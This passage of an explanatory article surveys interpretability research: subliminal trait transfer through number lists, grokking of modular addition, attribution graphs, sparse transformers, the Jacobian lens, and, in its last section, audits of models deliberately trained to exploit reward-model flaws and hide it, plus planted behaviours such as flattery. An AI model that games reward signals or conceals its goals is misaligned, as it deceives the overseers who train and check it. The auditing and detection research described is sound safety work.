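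The method of fine-tuning can matter as much as the data. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), developers freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. At rank 1, the addition to a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights is the product of one column and one row, so training sets 2,000 numbers instead of a million. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained student models on 25,800 number lists generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student trained with a rank-1 addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student whose weights were all trained on the same lists.

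Nief and colleagues saw no transfer when they trained all the weights, and concluded that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues reply that transfer needs far more data when all the weights are trained. Tang and colleagues observed transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model.

The effect can also depend on the system prompt. One of Nief's student models was trained on lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, under a system prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT. When asked about animals under the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.9 per cent under a prompt that introduced it as Qwen. A tester who tried only the second prompt would have missed the preference.

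The number lists contain information about the trait, though not in a form people notice. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared just as often but in no meaningful order. In one family of models, these lists still transferred 40 to 92 per cent of the preference, but in another they transferred only 5 to 36 per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a direction in its activations that has much the same effect as the teacher's system prompt.

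Computational methods can sometimes recover a trait that people cannot see in the training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work by Hu and colleagues, who recovered a teacher model's trait from its data by searching for a prompt. The same article describes a way to identify the trait from the changes in the student model's weights, without using the data.

### Explaining a network by its history

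In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra, then a researcher at New York University, argued that people who study trained networks pay too little attention to how the networks developed. She compared these researchers to naturalists before Darwin. Europeans once believed that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was being hospitable to a guest, a mistake that is hard to recognize without knowing how cuckoos evolved. Similarly, a pattern in a finished network may be left over from an early stage of training and no longer have a function.

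Saphra gives an example from her own work on text classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The classifiers fell into clusters, and a classifier's cluster predicted how well it would handle unfamiliar text. This suggested that training had led them to different final solutions, but the classifiers in the worse cluster might have just been slower to reach the better one. The finished classifiers alone could not settle the question, so Saphra and her colleagues checked copies saved during training. They found that classifiers near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it as training continued, although some others did move to the better cluster.

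She recommends repeating any analysis of a finished network on several copies saved earlier in training. This takes little extra work when the copies exist, as they do for the MultiBERTs. She accepts that some claims need only the finished network, such as the claim that a certain unit responds to a certain feature. She also accepts that claims about causes require experiments as well as observation.

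A complete history may still not show what the finished system computes. Lenski and colleagues had the full ancestry of an Avida organism, but they had to experiment on the organism to learn which instructions the EQU function depended on.

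## Can the trained weights be read instead?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study both the weights and the activations of trained networks. They disable or change parts of a network and observe the effect, much as Lenski and colleagues did with their Avida organism.

### A compiled program that nobody wrote

Software companies usually sell programs as machine instructions, which a compiler produces from source code the customer never sees. Security specialists can often reconstruct something like the source code from those instructions. Tsugrii (2025), in *Why Reverse Engineer Neural Networks?*, compares interpreting a network to this work, with the weights in place of the machine instructions.

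As Tsugrii points out, the comparison fails in one important respect, because nobody wrote the weights. A programmer wrote the original software, divided it into parts and gave each part a purpose, and some of that structure survives compiling. The weights have no original source to recover and no specification to check a proposed explanation against. The training script's role is closer to the compiler's. The training data are closer to the source, but they are examples rather than instructions.

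Training also does not necessarily put separate functions in separate parts of a network. Tsugrii describes a unit in an image network that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units and spreads each concept over many of them. Someone who studies a unit on its own may therefore find no single meaning for it.

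Even without an original, a network may compute its outputs by a method short enough to write down. The best-known example comes from arithmetic.

### Addition on a circle

In addition modulo 12, sums start again from zero when they reach 12, as hours do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113. Their main network had one layer and learned from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

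The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. It represents a number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w is 360°·k/P and k is a whole number. On an ordinary clock, P is 12 and k is 1, so each hour is 30°. The network then combines the two angles x and y with the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 10 + 3, x is 300° and y is 90°. The cosine and sine of x are 0.5 and −0.87, and those of y are 0 and 1. The first identity gives 0 + 0.87 = 0.87 and the second gives 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is 1 o'clock.

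Finally, the network scores every possible answer. If z is the angle of a candidate, its score is

cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

This is 1 for the correct answer and less for every other. But the neighbouring answers score 0.87 on a clock, and 0.998 when P is 113, so a small error could tip the balance. The network solves this by adding up the scores for several values of k. On the clock, two are enough to separate the neighbours:

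| Candidate answer to 10 + 3 | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The main network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Many formulas give correct sums, so Nanda and colleagues had to show that the network used this one. They found that cosines of this form, at the five frequencies, explained 95 per cent of the variation in its output scores. The explanation also implies formulas for parts of the network, and 433 of the network's 512 units closely followed a simple expression in sines and cosines of a single frequency. When the researchers replaced those units' activity with the expressions, the loss rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy did not change.

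They also found that deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably. Deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the parts the explanation leaves out were slightly harming the network's performance. When they removed the ten directions of activity that carry the five cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

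The training code contains nothing about angles. But the network was tiny, the task has a short, exact solution, and Nanda and colleagues write that the analysis took a lot of manual effort. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found the same identities in an image-generating network that learned to add numbers presented as pictures.

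### A different method for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that a network can also learn another way to add. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and varied how much each one could use attention. At one extreme the network set the attention weightings itself, and at the other the weightings were fixed and equal.

All the networks were trained on the same data, but those with strong attention tended to learn the method above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, while those with weak attention tended to learn another, called the Pizza. The switch between the two was abrupt, and wider networks needed stronger attention before they learned the Clock.

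The Pizza method also places numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two inputs. On the clock, 10 is at (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is at (0, 1), so the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07). Its direction from the centre is 15°, half the angle of the correct answer. The midpoint of 5 and 8, which also add to 1, is on the same line through the centre but on the other side. Each answer has its own line, and the network finds the line nearest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines are shaped like slices of pizza. The Clock has to multiply the inputs together, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary units compute easily.

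The Pizza has a weakness that gives it away. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the clock, so their midpoint is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. A Pizza network should therefore be less confident when its inputs are nearly opposite. The network with fixed attention behaved like this and the one with normal attention did not. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in the first network, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the output scores and the Clock formula 75 per cent. (The complete network compensates for the weakness by using several circles.)

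Both networks add correctly, so a user who saw only their answers could not tell them apart. Many networks used neither method. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, and 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in circles. Others placed them along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more general description that would cover the different solutions. Until researchers confirm such a description, someone who has explained one network has to check the explanation again when its developer retrains it with other settings.

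### Tracing one answer in a large model

By 2025 researchers were applying such methods to commercial language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Because superposition makes the model's own units hard to interpret, they trained a substitute to reproduce the units' effects using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. A researcher labels a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, the method calculates how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The result is a network of arrows called an attribution graph.

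In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model could have simply memorised that link. To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California ones, and the output changed to "Sacramento".

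The method can also reveal steps that don't appear in the output. Before the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit", were active. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature led the model to end the line with "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The companion paper on the method, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), reports that the best substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts, after the researchers had excluded the easy ones. For each graph, the researchers add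 correction terms, which nobody can interpret, to make the substitute's output match the original's. They then prune the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the share of the behaviour it explains by 20 per cent. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

The graphs also took the model's attention patterns as given, so they showed what information moved from one word to another but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain those patterns.

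### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections.

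The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a piece of text. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it. The program held everything else at its average value and required a loss of 0.15, which means that the part typically gives the right answer a probability of 86 per cent. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of ordinary networks with the same overall loss. When the researchers disabled only the small part, performance fell severely.

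The part that closes quotations has nine connections. One unit detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. Attention then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

A second task was to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The network detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far. For example, after eight tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.25, and a simple list with one has an average of 0.125. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.05, which is lower than the short simple list's. From this account, Gao and colleagues predicted that the network would mistake long nested lists for simple ones, and it did. This is better evidence for the account than a neat diagram, because the prediction was about inputs that nobody had tried. Ordinary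 networks of similar ability made the same mistake.

But Gao and colleagues explained only three of the 20 tasks by hand. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so the team does not expect them ever to match the most capable models. The team also began training sparse models to imitate existing ordinary ones, and could partly control an ordinary model's choices by changing a unit in the sparse model trained to imitate it.

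Most of these methods rely on the network's activity during particular inputs. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether weights can be explained individually. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse networks can be, far more than in ordinary networks.

### Words that a model is ready to use

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which covers much newer models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. It introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for linking patterns of activity to words. For every token in the vocabulary, the lens calculates how a small change in a layer's activations affects the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later in the text. Averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts gives each token a direction in the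 activations. The lens then lists the tokens whose directions best match the model's current activity.

In one example, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while it copied a sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the output.

To check that what the lens shows affects the model's answer, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. They then swapped the amounts of activity along the directions for soccer and rugby, leaving everything else unchanged. For example, activity of (3, 1, 7), with soccer first and rugby second, would become (1, 3, 7). After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

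The method partly guarantees such a result, because the lens selects directions that affect the model's output. In a stricter test, the researchers split the model's representation of a concept into the part that the lens can express and the rest. The first part typically made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for an equally large change to the rest.

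The lens therefore captures much of what the model can report, but little of its activity. The readable part accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in any layer. When the researchers suppressed this part, the model could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. The model can also use information that the lens does not show. For instance, it correctly continued a passage with an adjective, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the question asked for the part of speech. The lens covers only concepts that match a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model.

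### A microprocessor as a test case

All these checks compare an explanation with the network's behaviour, because nobody knows the network's true design. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a system whose design is known, the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers. They applied the methods to a simulation of the processor running three video games.

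The simulation showed the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. When the researchers disabled the transistors one at a time, some proved necessary for only one of the games. But each transistor performs a small logical step that isn't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor. Other methods found some real structure, such as the processor's clock signal, but all the methods together did not reveal how the chip processes information. Complete access to the parts was not enough, and researchers who have all of a network's weights are in a similar position.

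One reply is that interpretability researchers now use more demanding tests. Disabling a part shows at most that a system needs it, and can miss parts that have a substitute, as with redundant Avida instructions. Swapping Texas for California inside a model tests a more specific claim, because the explanation predicts which new answer should appear. A "Donkey Kong transistor" would fail such a test, since switching it on during another game would not produce Donkey Kong. In a network that does modular addition, researchers replaced most of the units with formulas and the network still worked.

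These replies have merit, but the successes are a selected sample. Tsugrii lists the objection that researchers may be studying an interpretable 1 per cent of large models while the important remainder stays opaque. Lindsey and colleagues write that finding no problem in a model with their method would be only very modest evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed one.

### Searching for a planted goal

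Developers can create a test with a known answer by training a model to have a hidden goal and asking others to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws that the documents described but that it had not been trained to exploit.

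Four teams who did not know the goal investigated the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal using interpretability methods, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal it. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the goal.

This shows that outsiders with enough access can find a hidden goal, but it is weak evidence about which kind of access matters. If exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail and access made no difference, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the fourth team. Every team had both the weights and the data or neither, so the result can't separate the value of the two. The teams also differed in their members and methods.

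Researchers have since used the newer methods on models trained to have the same kind of goal. Lindsey and colleagues asked one for the best ingredient in a soup, and it answered "Chocolate". Features representing the flaws of reward models were active in every conversation with a user. Suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables", although a separate, stronger route led directly from recipes to chocolate. In Anthropic's 2026 work, the Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model of this kind. But these researchers already knew what the developers had trained into the models, which makes a search much easier.

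*AuditBench*, a 2026 paper by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, tests auditing tools on a larger scale. An AI agent uses different sets of tools to investigate 56 models in which developers planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. Tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only let it question the model from outside. Some tools that had worked well on their own did not help the agent. The agent also found the behaviour more easily in models trained on documents describing it than in models trained on example conversations.
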